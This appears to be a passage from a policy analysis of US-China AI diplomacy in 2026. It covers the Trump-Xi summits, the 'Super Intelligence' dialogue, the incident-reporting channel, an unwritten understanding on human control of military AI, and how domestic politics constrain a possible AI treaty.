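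The Paris climate agreement shows that the two countries can join an agreement at the same time. The Standing Committee voted to ratify it on 3 September 2016, and the same day Xi and President Obama handed their formal documents to the UN secretary-general in Hangzhou. Obama had joined on his own authority, so Beijing did not have to rely on the Senate's approval. China also stayed in after the United States left, though this was fairly easy because the agreement lets each country set its own target.

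A two-country AI treaty could take effect only when the governments exchange ratification documents, as New START did between the United States and Russia in February 2011. Neither government would then be bound alone, which would remove *c* from the calculation almost entirely. This would not help if one government preferred the other's unilateral halt to any treaty.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

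Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The September meeting produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, also reported the dialogue and the channel but called the subject artificial intelligence.

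Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the dialogue is part of the trade consultations and that a first session had already taken place. Putting trade officials in charge makes it easier to exchange AI commitments for concessions on tariffs or chips. It may also leave the Chinese military, whose consent would matter most for inspections, somewhat removed from the talks.

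Bessent described the incident channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for the next exchange.

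At the Shenzhen meeting, the leaders also reached an understanding about AI in war. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), the Treasury secretary told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase covers every military decision, but the second covers only major actions. Nobody can check which the leaders meant, because, as VOA pointed out, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

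| Understanding | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular dialogue, September | Fact sheet | Official statements |
| Incident channel, September | Fact sheet | Official statements |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | No written statement of it |

The military understanding followed a narrower one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

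### A slowdown that neither leader wanted

American executives and researchers had spent much of September asking for a slower pace. Trump and Xi both rebuffed them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article. The most direct statement of Beijing's position came from Trump, who wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

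Trump had an interest in saying so, and his reports of Xi's views are not always reliable. He also wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Xi's own remarks, about human control and managing the rivalry, are compatible with rejecting a slowdown, but also with accepting limits if the United States did too. So the talks did not settle whether Chinese leaders would prefer a treaty to an American halt that left China free of limits.

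The governments also disagree about who should oversee AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wanted the United Nations to have the central role. VOA reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A council of the two governments, as in MIRI's draft, would probably be easier to get through the Senate than a UN body but would give Beijing less of what it asks for.

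### What Trump and Bessent told Americans

On CNBC, Bessent distinguished the military understanding from the AI race, saying that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He said the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. He was in effect telling Americans that the agreement did not require any company to give anything up. Ten days earlier he had given a New York audience a longer agenda, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list that exchange.

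Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and repeated that whoever wins the technology wins. He told Fox News that both governments wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would rule out almost any ceiling on training, since a ceiling would first affect the value of AI companies.

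None of these understandings needed a legislature's vote because none is a treaty or creates a legal duty. The US president can set up a dialogue or a warning channel as part of ordinary diplomacy, and Chinese law does not require the Standing Committee to approve such announcements. Either government could abandon the understandings at any time without breaking any law.

The military understanding still needs ratification in Putnam's broad sense, which here means the cooperation of the two armed forces. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. In June Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced bills meant to preserve human responsibility in American military decisions, but Congress has not passed them. An understanding that limits commanders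 only in principle can last despite the planned expansion and the lack of legislation, because nobody has to decide what it forbids.

### Who claimed to be constrained

Trump's stated limits were his own preferences. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November he cited the money at stake. In accounts of the two summits, he does not tell Xi that the Senate would reject a stronger deal. At Shenzhen he said nearly the opposite, that he and Xi would never have trouble while they both held power (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). A president who presents himself as fully in charge cannot easily use Congress as an excuse later.

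Those accounts also do not record Xi citing opposition from the army, the ministries or the public as a limit on what he could agree to. This fits Putnam's expectation about dictatorships, but it is weak evidence for it, because the leaders were not bargaining over anything that would have harmed those groups much. Negotiators may also cite such limits in private.

Outside analysts saw more constraint on the American side than Trump admitted. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing saw divisions within the administration behind the latest chip restrictions, which gave it a reason to build a personal relationship with Trump. The Treasury and State Departments had helped draft those restrictions, and the heads of both sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thought a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states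 after his party's election losses (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A Chinese promise to buy American crops could act as a side payment.

The new Democratic majorities could weaken Trump's bargaining position in a different way. VOA reported that after the Shenzhen meeting Representative Ansari wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI development and could not wait until 2027. Chinese officials who thought she might succeed would have reason to offer little now and see whether Congress stopped American companies without any concession from China. Trump would probably veto such a pause, so this strategy is unlikely to work before 2029.

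Trump and Xi planned to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (4 December 2026). The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over chips or minerals could interrupt the dialogue before the two sides agree on what to report through it.
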